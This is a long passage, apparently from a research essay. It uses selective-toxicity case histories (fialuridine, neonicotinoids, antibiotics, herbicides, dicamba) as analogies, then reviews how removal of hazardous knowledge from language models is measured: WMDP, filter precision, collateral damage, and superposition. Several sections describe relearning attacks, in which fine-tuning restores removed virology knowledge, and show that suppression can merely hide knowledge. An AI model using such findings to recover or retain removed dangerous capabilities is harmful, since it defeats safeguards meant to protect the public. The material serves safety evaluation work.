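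The harm again came through mitochondria, this time through their DNA. Jolly, Douglas and colleagues explain in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* (2020) that human mitochondria take in fialuridine through a transport protein and build it into their DNA. The enzyme that copies the DNA can't get past several fialuridine units in a row. The cell can keep going for weeks on the mitochondria it already has, which helps explain why the patients seemed well for so long.

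Mouse mitochondria appear to lack the transport protein. The patients took 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) lists earlier animal studies that had found no significant abnormalities, including at 50 milligrams per kilogram a day for 90 days in mice and 25 for 30 days in monkeys. After the deaths, the drug's developer, Eli Lilly, tried to reproduce the illness in rats by giving them up to 510 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 2,000 times the highest human dose, for ten weeks. The rats' livers and mitochondria showed changes, but all the rats survived without liver failure. Toxicologists commonly raise the dose to make a rare or slow harm visible, but this works poorly if the drug can't easily reach the part of the cell that it damages.

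Short studies were a separate problem because they could fail to give a clear warning even in a sensitive species. Woodchucks carry a virus similar to hepatitis B. In a study that ended shortly before the human trial began, six infected woodchucks received 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of fialuridine a day for 28 days. Fat built up in the livers of two, but also in one of the six untreated animals, so the researchers could draw no conclusion. After the trial, they gave woodchucks the same daily dose for 12 weeks. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), every treated animal died or had to be put down between days 78 and 111.

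The usual blood test for liver damage was also hard to interpret. It measures enzymes that leak from injured liver cells, but these enzymes also rise when the immune system destroys cells infected with hepatitis B, which is a sign of recovery. Investigators in an earlier fialuridine trial had taken such rises as evidence that the drug was working. In the patients whose livers later failed, the enzymes barely rose. An early assay also suggested that half the drug left the blood within one to four hours, but a more sensitive one, ready only in the month the trial collapsed, measured 28 to 30 hours.

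People disagreed afterwards about whether there had been warnings. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence and no existing evidence that should have prevented the trial. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the animal studies had strongly indicated liver toxicity, and that harm to patients in three earlier trials should have ended the research. The later rat experiment makes the claim about animals hard to accept, but the claim about patients has more support. One man had died four months after finishing a 28-day course, in what the Institute now regards as a clear case of fialuridine poisoning. The investigators had suspected this and discussed his death with regulators before going ahead, and they stopped the next trial quickly because they remembered his case.

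Nobody found a way to make fialuridine safe, but researchers found better ways to detect its toxicity. Xu and colleagues tested it in mice whose livers were mostly human cells. At 400 milligrams per kilogram a day, these mice were seriously ill by the third day, while ordinary mice tolerated the dose for two weeks. The damage appeared only in the human parts of the liver. Signs of toxicity were measurable even at 2.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, ten times the highest dose in the trial. Jolly and colleagues found that a human liver cell line also reproduced the harm, but only after two weeks of dosing.

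These models are persuasive for fialuridine, but their designers already knew what harm to look for. A drug that harmed another organ, or took a year to cause harm, could pass both tests. The Institute of Medicine recommended dosing animals for at least as long as patients, and following patients for at least six months if a drug might alter DNA. It doubted that any of its proposals would have prevented the deaths. It also warned that a typical early trial, with 20 to 40 patients, misses most harmful effects.

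### Insecticides that spared mammals and killed bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that overstimulate a receptor in the nervous system. They bind the insect version much more tightly than the mammalian one, which made them far safer for farmers than many older insecticides. But bees are insects too, so this difference does not protect them. Plants also absorb the chemicals and carry them into the pollen and nectar that bees collect.

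In the 1990s, French beekeepers began reporting losses near sunflowers treated with imidacloprid, the first widely used neonicotinoid. In 2008, dust from maize seed coated with clothianidin, another neonicotinoid, poisoned more than 11,000 honeybee colonies in south-western Germany. In 2013, the European Commission suspended the use of imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam on crops that attract bees. In 2018, it banned all outdoor use of the three (*Phylogenomic and functional characterization of an evolutionary conserved cytochrome P450-based insecticide detoxification mechanism in bees*).

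Some neonicotinoids are much less poisonous to bees than others. Imidacloprid is more than 500 times as toxic to bumblebees as thiacloprid, a related compound. Manjon, Troczka and colleagues (2018) investigated why in *Unravelling the Molecular Determinants of Bee Sensitivity to Neonicotinoid Insecticides*. Several of them worked for Bayer, which sold both chemicals. They first compared how well the two compounds bound to receptors from bees' heads and found practically no difference. In honeybees, the concentration needed to displace half of a competing chemical was 1.2 nanomolar for imidacloprid and 1.1 for thiacloprid.

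The difference lies in how fast bees break the compounds down. When the researchers gave honeybees a drug that disables a large family of detoxifying enzymes, the P450s, the bees became more than 170 times as sensitive to thiacloprid but only 2.7 times as sensitive to imidacloprid. The team then produced 27 honeybee P450s one at a time in cultured cells. One of them, CYP9Q3, broke down thiacloprid efficiently but had little effect on imidacloprid. Fruit flies given the gene for this enzyme became more than ten times as resistant to thiacloprid and no more resistant to imidacloprid, which shows that this one enzyme can protect a living insect.

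Chemists can now use the enzymes and the modified flies to screen new insecticides before exposing bees to them. The work also helps identify dangerous mixtures. Earlier researchers had found that the fungicides triflumizole and propiconazole, which inhibit P450s, made honeybees 1,141 and 559 times as sensitive to thiacloprid, respectively. A farmer could therefore poison bees by combining two products that are each fairly safe for them, much as some insecticides remove rice's protection against propanil.

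Not all bees have the same protection. The red mason bee lacks this group of enzymes but tolerates thiacloprid well, apparently because related enzymes do a similar job, according to *Genomic insights into neonicotinoid sensitivity in the solitary bee Osmia bicornis*. But extracts from the alfalfa leafcutter bee did not break down either compound in experiments reviewed in the European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the active substance flupyradifurone*. An insecticide that kills few bees can still harm them. *Early-Life Sublethal Thiacloprid Exposure to Honey Bee Larvae* reports lasting effects on learning in adult bees that had received non-lethal doses as larvae. The European Union declined to renew thiacloprid's approval in 2020, mainly because of possible harm to human reproduction and contamination of groundwater rather than risks to bees.

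### Antibiotics and the loss of gut bacteria

For decades, chemists developing antibiotics mostly asked whether a drug killed bacteria and spared human cells. Clindamycin met both criteria. But in 1974, doctors in St. Louis reported that, of 200 patients who had taken it, about a fifth had diarrhoea and a tenth had severe inflammation of the colon. Four years later, researchers traced the inflammation to toxins from *Clostridioides difficile*.

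The drug removes the bacteria that suppress *C. difficile*, as clindamycin did in the mice. Some of these bacteria convert bile acids into forms that stop *C. difficile* from growing. *C. difficile* survives as spores, which antibiotics don't kill, and multiplies once the drug level falls. A safety test on human cells would not show this, because the cells are unharmed until another organism attacks them.

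English hospitals reduced *C. difficile* infections largely by changing what they prescribed. From about 2006 they cut their use of fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins, two broad groups of antibiotics, and cases fell by roughly 80% over the following years. Hospitals were also improving their hygiene at the time, so the fall alone doesn't prove that prescribing was responsible. Genetic sequencing by researchers in Oxford provides better evidence. Better hygiene should have reduced infections with all strains, but in the cases the researchers studied, infections with fluoroquinolone-resistant strains almost disappeared while infections with other strains did not fall in the same way.

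Narrower drugs also help. Fidaxomicin kills *C. difficile* but leaves more of the other gut bacteria alive than vancomycin, the older treatment. In a large trial published in 2011, the infection returned in 15% of patients on fidaxomicin and 25% of those on vancomycin. Doctors can also replace the missing bacteria. In a small Dutch trial from 2013, one infusion of a healthy donor's stool cured 13 of 16 patients with recurring infections, compared with 4 of 13 who received vancomycin alone. Neither treatment makes the original antibiotic more selective, so a drug like lolamicin would be useful if it works in people.

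### Weeds that acquired the crop's defences

Wheat survives diclofop and rice survives propanil because the crops break the herbicides down faster than the weeds do. Farmers could rely on this only while the weeds remained slower at it. A field may contain millions of weeds, and a few break the chemical down slightly faster than the rest. Those few survive and set seed, and spraying every year repeats the selection.

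In 1982 Australian researchers described a population of ryegrass, a common weed of wheat, that survived the herbicide diclofop. It also tolerated chlorsulfuron, a herbicide that blocks a different enzyme and that nobody had sprayed on it. Many resistant weeds have a mutated target that the herbicide no longer fits, but such a mutation would not normally protect them from a herbicide with another target. In 1991 a group in Adelaide found that the resistant ryegrass broke down chlorsulfuron in much the same way as wheat does, and faster than ordinary ryegrass does.

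Weeds that resist herbicides by breaking them down are especially hard for farmers to control, because one enzyme can break down many chemicals. In 2021 researchers put a single gene for a P450 enzyme from resistant ryegrass into rice, and the rice became resistant to herbicides with at least five different modes of action. So switching to a new herbicide, the usual response to resistance, may fail on the first spray. Wheat needs its own P450s to survive many of the same herbicides, so chemists have few obvious ways to make one that wheat can break down and the weed can't.

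Barnyardgrass followed a similar course in rice. American farmers had relied on propanil for about thirty years when resistant populations appeared in Arkansas around 1990. These plants had much more aryl acylamidase, the same type of enzyme that protects rice from propanil. Researchers could restore propanil's effect by adding chemicals that block the enzyme, but these can also block it in rice, so the farmer has to find a dose that removes the weed's protection but not the crop's. Many growers changed to other herbicides, including quinclorac, and by the end of the 1990s some Arkansas barnyardgrass was resistant to both propanil and quinclorac.

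No redesign has solved the problem for long. Farmers slow resistance by mixing herbicides, rotating crops and keeping surviving weeds from reseeding. Australian grain growers, for example, collect or crush ryegrass seed as they harvest. Making more of a detoxifying enzyme doesn't protect a weed's seed from being crushed, although weeds might eventually evolve to shed their seed before harvest.

### Dicamba in neighbouring fields

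Dicamba imitates a plant hormone and kills broad-leaved plants by distorting their growth. Soybeans are among the most sensitive. Monsanto gave them a soil bacterium's gene for an enzyme that breaks down dicamba, so that farmers could spray it on the growing crop to kill weeds that glyphosate no longer controlled. This worked as intended in the sprayed field.

But the neighbouring soybeans often lacked the gene. Some dicamba drifts as droplets during spraying, as any herbicide can. It also evaporates from leaves and soil for hours or days after spraying, and the vapour can travel well beyond the field. Less than a thousandth of the normal dose is enough to curl the leaves of an ordinary soybean. American farmers could first legally spray the new soybeans with dicamba in 2017. By October of that year, state authorities had opened about 2,700 investigations, and Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist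 at the University of Missouri, estimated that 3.6 million acres of soybeans had been damaged.

The manufacturers had already reformulated dicamba to make it less volatile, but some still evaporated. Many farmers wanted to mix the product with glyphosate, which made the spray more acidic and restored some of the volatility. Regulators added training requirements, wider buffers, and wind-speed limits and cut-off dates for spraying. Even after the stricter rules of 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency received about 3,500 reports of damage in the 2021 season. Federal courts cancelled the approvals in 2020 and again in 2024, and in 2025 the agency proposed allowing the spraying again with further restrictions.

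Some farmers bought resistant seed mainly to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray, an option that orchards and vegetable farms did not have.

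## Deciding what must go, what must stay and how to measure both

Before removing a capability from a model, a developer has to specify which knowledge should go and which nearby knowledge should stay, and choose measurements that would detect a failure to remove the first or keep the second. With too little testing, a removal can look selective when it isn't. Someone who inspected only the fields sprayed with dicamba would have made the same mistake, because the new soybeans there survived.

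### Specifying the forget set

A forget set usually contains both text for the removal method to use and questions for testing the result. The two should be separate, because if the method trains on the test questions, the model may lose those particular answers but keep the related knowledge.

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists set out the steps an attacker would have to take and wrote questions about the knowledge those steps require. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

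A public test can't contain the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing it would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, such as research that leads up to hazardous work or one part of a larger attack. They concentrated on offensive knowledge, so that a model could forget it and still know about laboratory safety. They also wrote chemistry questions but did not try to remove chemistry knowledge from any model, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

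A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. This assumes that hazardous knowledge disappears along with closely related knowledge, and Li and colleagues report some evidence that it does. A high score is harder to interpret because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Their forget text for biology was the research papers behind the questions. These papers also contain a good deal of ordinary biology, so they are an imprecise guide to what should be removed. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning a fact is harder when the model learned it from a passage that also contained facts to keep. The tested methods tended to remove both kinds of fact at a similar rate.

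### What harmless stand-ins can show

Researchers whose models are too small for WMDP test removal on ordinary subjects instead. Rathi and Radford, for example, removed medicine, a whole field with much of its own vocabulary. A dangerous capability may be a small part of a field and share its vocabulary with the rest. Success with medicine shows that a method can separate two neighbouring fields, but dividing a single field may be harder.

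Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's automatic classifier supplied the topic labels, and articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained some biology, so the proxy realistically tests how a method copes with imperfect labels. It is less realistic in that biology made up 3.7% of the text, probably a larger share than dangerous material would in real training data. The model was too small for WMDP, so the researchers could measure only loss.

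The same team removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could deliberately mislabel a chosen share and measure how much worse a method performed. But two languages have far less in common than two branches of biology.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, to represent a specialised or private codebase. They removed it from models meant to keep their general programming ability, and did the same with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, against 16 billion tokens of general material. The general material included other scientific papers in the same format, so a high loss on virology could not be due to the model never having seen a research paper.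 Lisp is a good test of whether a model can lose a narrow skill and keep a broad one. But Lisp looks unlike most other code, whereas malicious code can look much like ordinary code, so Lisp may be easier to separate than a real threat.

### How much harmless text a filter removes

Nobody has labelled every document in a real training set by hand, so an automatic filter usually has to decide which ones belong to the forget set. Two figures describe its errors:

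precision = hazardous documents flagged / all documents flagged

recall = hazardous documents flagged / all hazardous documents

Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that had 44% precision at 98% recall and led to the removal of more than 8% of the training data. In the original source, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), these figures describe a simpler tool, which flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms. In some versions of the experiment, a neural classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and returned many to the training set. Used alone, the word list removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

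The test set for the word list had 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 contained the kind of biology that WMDP asks about. Applying the exact precision and recall gives:

hazardous documents flagged = 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616

all documents flagged = 10,616 / 0.4402 ≈ 24,116

harmless documents flagged = 24,116 − 10,616 = 13,500

So about 56% of the flagged documents were harmless. This figure applies only to the test set, where more than a third of the documents were hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web, and a filter's precision usually falls when its target is rarer.

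O'Brien and colleagues also published figures that let us estimate the word list's precision on web documents. They had a larger language model judge 74,865 web documents that the list had flagged, and it marked 8,538 as hazardous, or about 11%. The main training set had about 410 million documents, so the list removed about 34.5 million. If the larger model judged correctly and its sample was typical, about 30.6 million of those were harmless, or 89%. Using the test-set precision instead would give 19.3 million.

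Another of their results fits the higher estimate. When the neural classifier screened the flagged documents at an ordinary threshold, it removed 0.94% of the training set, which is also about 11% of what the word list had flagged. The two estimates are not independent, because the classifier was trained partly on the larger model's judgements.

"Harmless" here means only that a document lacked the target biology. Removing so many harmless documents lowered the average score on general tests by only about half a percentage point. Any damage was probably mostly to ordinary biology and medicine, where the listed terms are common, and would barely affect a general average.

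### Why the close retain set matters most

Li and colleagues collected general biology and computing papers as retain sets to go with their forget sets. However, they trained with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their unlearning method, RMU, worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. The treated model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They consider this loss a flaw and recommend that later researchers use the biology and computing retain sets.

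The choice of retain set can reverse the ranking of two methods. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter had the better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge when they measured the loss on culture, geography and history. The weak filter did better on medicine, chemistry and environmental science because the strict one had deleted those subjects, and a developer with medical customers needs this second comparison.

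Unlearning generally does more damage to knowledge that is closer to the forget set. *TOFU* (2024) is an early benchmark in which models learn facts about invented authors and then have to forget some of those authors. Scores for the remaining invented authors fell sharply, scores for real authors fell less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

Su, Shah and Le measured this more systematically in *PreUnlearn* (2026). They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same subject and on the other nine subjects. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so perplexity triples when the loss rises by about 1.1.

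The researchers used three unlearning methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The average damage followed the same order in every combination. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to have a higher loss on the forget set, perplexity in the larger model rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same subject and 2.4 times on the others. Su and colleagues summarise such results as a collateral damage ratio:

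collateral damage ratio = rise in loss on the tested text / rise in loss on the forget set

A ratio of 0 means the unlearning was perfectly selective, and 1 means it damaged the tested text as much as the target. The averages above give a ratio of about 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for unrelated ones. That is very poor selectivity, but gradient ascent used no retain text in this experiment. The other two methods did much less damage but also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

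A multiple-choice test on the gradient-ascent model gave smaller differences. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on the others.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using only the texts. The best predictor was the distance between the two sets' average positions in a numerical map of meaning. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 between predicted and actual damage, but a control experiment on one of the models gave only 0.54 to 0.59, so the prediction's reliability is unclear. Even a rough prediction could help a developer decide which neighbouring subjects to test first.

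### Tests in which the two sets overlap

Most benchmarks test forgetting and retention with separate questions, but a real question can involve both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. The question is medical, but the drug is a toxin that also appears in discussions of biological weapons.

They modified four existing benchmarks, including WMDP, to create such overlap. In one test they put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt. They scored the answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question it reproduced. On WMDP, five methods scored between 0.19 and 0.33 when the retain question stood alone and between 0.03 and 0.10 when it followed a forget question. One treated model could still give a recognisable account of Euler's theorem, a result in number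 theory, but produced nothing useful about it when a virology question came first.

The results table has no score for the untreated model on the combined prompts. Answering two questions at once might lower the score even without unlearning, so the drop in score probably somewhat overstates the damage from unlearning.

In the other test, Hu and colleagues took ordinary exam questions on subjects such as algebra and replaced one wrong option with a term common in the forget text, which left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for the model treated with RMU, while scores for most other methods barely changed. This suggests that RMU made the model react to the vocabulary of the forbidden subject, even in unrelated questions.

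Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, made the overlap part of the data. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. One text in each pair puts the concept to harmful use and the other puts it to benign use. They fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful kind, and had another language model rate the answers for harm and helpfulness:

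separation = helpfulness score − harm score

For comparison, they fine-tuned one version only on the benign texts and trained another to refuse the harmful prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, were:

| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
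| Then treated with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then treated with SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then treated with UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then treated with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on benign text only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained to refuse harmful prompts | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. The other three methods kept more of the helpful answers but left harm scores at least two and a half times the original model's. RMU did best but achieved only half the separation of the model trained without the harmful texts. Its separation was higher in larger models of another family and reached 0.53 at 32 billion weights, but Kale and Harris did not train a benign-only version at that size.

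The concept often mattered more than the method. In the 8-billion-parameter model, all four methods separated harmful from benign uses well for encryption but poorly for automation. In a smaller model from the other family, automation was among the best-separated concepts for three of the four methods.

An older model wrote the harmful texts and a newer one wrote the benign ones, so a method might separate them by style. The benchmark also leaves out the most catastrophic subjects. Many of its benign texts concern defence or education, and these may be easier to tell apart from harmful uses than harmful and benign versions of the same laboratory procedure would be from each other.

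### Loss and accuracy

Loss is a sensitive measure that works even for small models, but a removal method can raise it just by making the model less likely to use a subject's vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a simple correction to each treated model's token probabilities before measuring loss. If this were the only change, the correction would bring the loss back down.

Accuracy is closer to what a user experiences. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% on questions with four options, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They made two stricter versions. One kept only 868 questions that other models could not answer correctly from the options alone. The other left the list of options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately.

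An unfiltered model scored 43% on the first stricter version and 36% on the second. A model trained without the flagged documents scored 35% on the first, where it seemed to have kept some of the knowledge, but 24% on the second, which is no better than chance.

Scores can also fall when knowledge is only suppressed. The test usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Scrambled activations make those probabilities nearly random, so the score falls to about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations on the forbidden subject, lowered WMDP scores well, but the scores rose again quickly after fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text. That text could hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so much of the knowledge must still have been there. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use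 Concepts in Large Language Models*, likewise treats a lower WMDP score as insufficient evidence of removal.

### Comparing methods fairly

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act. A higher setting usually removes more of the target and does more collateral damage, so a researcher can make almost any method look effective or gentle by choosing the setting. A fairer comparison fixes the damage that is acceptable and then asks how much each method removes:

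maximise forget loss, subject to retain loss ≤ original retain loss + ε

where ε is the largest increase the developer will accept. Shilov and colleagues did much the same by plotting forget loss against retain loss throughout training and comparing methods at equal retain loss. The comparison still depends on which retain set goes into the formula, and ε should be smaller for knowledge that customers rely on.

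Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further reduction requires more training than the last. A gap of 0.1 may represent a few hours of training early on and weeks of it near the end. Roland and colleagues solve this by converting loss into training compute. They train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve, L(s), to its loss on a subject after s training steps. They then read the curve backwards to find the step at which the baseline was as good as the treated model:

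compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of treated model) / L⁻¹(final loss of baseline)

If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and the treated model is only as good at virology as the baseline was at step 2,000, the compute ratio for virology is 0.2. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the model should keep and 0 for everything it should lose. Rathi and Radford report a similar measure, a 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine in their largest models, which would correspond to a ratio of about 0.00014.

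A ratio of 0 is rarely attainable. In one experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained a model without any stories on one topic, and it still had a ratio of 0.65 for that topic. The other stories had presumably taught it most of the necessary language. The ratio also uses loss to measure ability, so it can't show whether a model would fail at an actual task.

Shilov and colleagues instead convert a model's loss into an equivalent amount of training data. Deliberate labelling errors had caused their removal method to miss 144 million tokens of Spanish. The treated model's loss on Spanish text matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the missed text. They call this fraction leakage.

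### Relearning tests

A relearning test, like the one Glarou and Jaggi ran with PubMed text, measures how quickly a capability returns when researchers fine-tune the treated model on the forget subject. Any capable model can learn a new subject fairly quickly, so researchers need to compare the treated model with one that never had the knowledge.

Some researchers measure how much training text a model needs to fully regain a removed capability. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered one 85 million and the strictly filtered one 92 million. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds of that amount and the RMU model less than a tenth.

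Others fix the amount of text and measure how much of the capability has returned. The budget then determines what a good result means:

| Test | Fine-tuning text | What the budget represents |
|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | about 0.5 million tokens per subject | about 1% of the original text on each subject |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million tokens | two passes through a large collection of specialist papers |

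Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited attacker, and that anyone with much more text or compute should expect partial recovery even from a filtered model. A model that passed their test might still fail after 13 million tokens. A small budget may be realistic for a private codebase, because an attacker would have little to train on, but it is less reassuring for virology, where the published literature is large. The test by O'Brien and colleagues matches that threat much better. It took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, so an attacker with fairly modest resources could run it.

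The content of the text matters as well as the amount. If it contains the answers to the test questions, the model may simply be learning them. Hu and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on text that left the answers out. With gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap with the original model's answers rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after fine-tuning on related text, and to 0.17 after fine-tuning on general college biology. Even twenty paragraphs of meaningless Latin filler raised it to 0.15, although the filler had no such effect on one of the other benchmarks.

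### Signs of a misleading result

General damage can look like successful removal even in a relearning test, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly. Shilov and colleagues' method, which confines biology to a part of the network and then deletes that part, left the model slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had received about 5% less training. They therefore repeated the relearning test on filtered models taken from earlier in training, when those had the same retain loss as their model. In the later stages, their model relearned biology no more slowly than the weakly filtered one.

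An average loss can also rise because of a few tokens. If the loss on one token in a hundred rises by 100, the average rises by 1. The model then appears to have lost a lot of knowledge, even though it predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before. A plot of the loss on each token would reveal this. Shilov and colleagues made one and found that the loss had risen moderately across many biology tokens.

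A broad exam average, reported alone, may hide damage to the close retain set. MMLU, the exam that most of these studies use for general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If each counts equally, a 40-point fall in virology lowers the average by only 0.7 points. After Li and colleagues applied RMU to a model with 7 billion weights, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, despite the heavy losses in virology and computer security.

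Without a relearning test, even careful checks can give false confidence. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the treated model's activations, and these did little better than chance. An automated search for prompts that extract the answers also failed after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded within 50 on the untreated model. They concluded that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge, but this is hard to reconcile with how quickly RMU-treated models relearned in later experiments. Kale and Harris did not test relearning either. Among their models that saw the harmful texts, the one trained to refuse had the best separation score, though it may have kept all its harmful knowledge.

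## How much dangerous and useful skills share inside a model

A developer can remove a dangerous skill from a trained model and spare related useful skills only if they already differ in the model's weights or activations. Researchers have found such a difference for some harmful behaviour, such as the readiness to answer harmful requests, but for dangerous knowledge they have found at most a difference of degree.

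### Fitting many concepts into few dimensions

For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in this space. A point far along the "virus" direction would mean that the model is representing viruses strongly.

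Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that a network with thousands of dimensions per layer seems to represent millions of concepts, even though a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents concepts, or features, as directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, which represented more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active.

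Levine illustrates the idea with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along its direction. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then

reading of feature 1 = 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31

The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The table extends the example to all five features and shows the effect of deleting direction 1 from the layer.

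| Feature | Angle | Reading when only feature 1 is active | Reading when features 1 and 2 are active | Reading when only this feature is active, after deleting direction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.90 |

When only feature 1 is active, features 2 and 5 each give a false reading of 0.31. The network can cancel these by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, but this also lowers feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.69. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in trained toy models.

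Deleting direction 1 eliminates feature 1, but it also weakens features 2 and 5 by about 10% and features 3 and 4 by about 65%, even if they represent unrelated concepts. The damage would be much smaller in a real layer because it has room for very many almost perpendicular directions. Deleting a direction weakens another feature by the square of their overlap, so an overlap of 0.1 weakens the feature by only 1%.

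Crowding alone may therefore not prevent selective removal. Two skills that use the same feature are harder to separate. Deleting the direction for viruses, for example, would harm both the dangerous and the useful work that relies on it. Researchers also have to find the right directions, which aren't labeled in the weights. The mathematical guarantees for finding them assume that features occur in well-mixed combinations, but Levine points out that real features tend to occur together, as those of virology and general biology presumably do.

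### What one fact shares with another

Two harmless facts can overlap heavily inside a model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the weight change that would make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This change had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the one that would remove "The capital of Spain is Madrid", where 1 means two changes have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

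This is because "Paris" can become less likely in many ways. The model could lose the link between Paris and France, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital", or the knowledge that an answer should follow "is". Either of the last two losses would damage every sentence about capitals.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) repeated the comparison with translations. The similarity was only about 0.5 for the same fact in German or Spanish, and lower in Russian and Portuguese. So a change aimed at the fact about Paris would affect the capital of Spain more than the same fact about Paris in German. The sharing seems to depend on the form of the sentence at least as much as its meaning. Facts of a different kind, such as the composition of water, had a similarity of 0.07 to 0.10. These figures cover only the first step of unlearning in a model with about 1 billion weights, and a complete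 run could behave differently.

Sondej and Yang also found that the damage to the Madrid fact would fall in stripes along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, each of which corresponds to a single dimension of the activations or gradients. When they protected individual weights that looked risky, the unwanted effect was still 33% as large as the intended one. Protecting whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%. Even whole rows and columns were too coarse for their purposes, because one dimension can help represent several things (superposition), so they turned to directions that span many dimensions.

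### The strongest directions in dangerous text

The standard way to find such directions is to run a model on many texts and plot its activations as a cloud of points. In two dimensions, the cloud might look like a tilted cigar. The long axis is the first principal direction, and the short axis, at right angles to it, is the second. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from the centre, measured along that direction. If the variance is 9 along the cigar and 1 across it, the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. The same calculation in a real layer gives thousands of directions, ranked from highest variance to lowest.

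Sondej and colleagues identified the strongest directions in a model's activations on a forget set of paraphrased biology facts from the WMDP benchmark. They used the activations entering the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately and probably stores much of a model's factual knowledge. They then measured how much the activations on their retain set, ordinary biology web pages, varied along the same directions. They report that the 50 strongest forget directions accounted for 36.4% of the retain set's variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 30.5% in Qwen3.5-9B.

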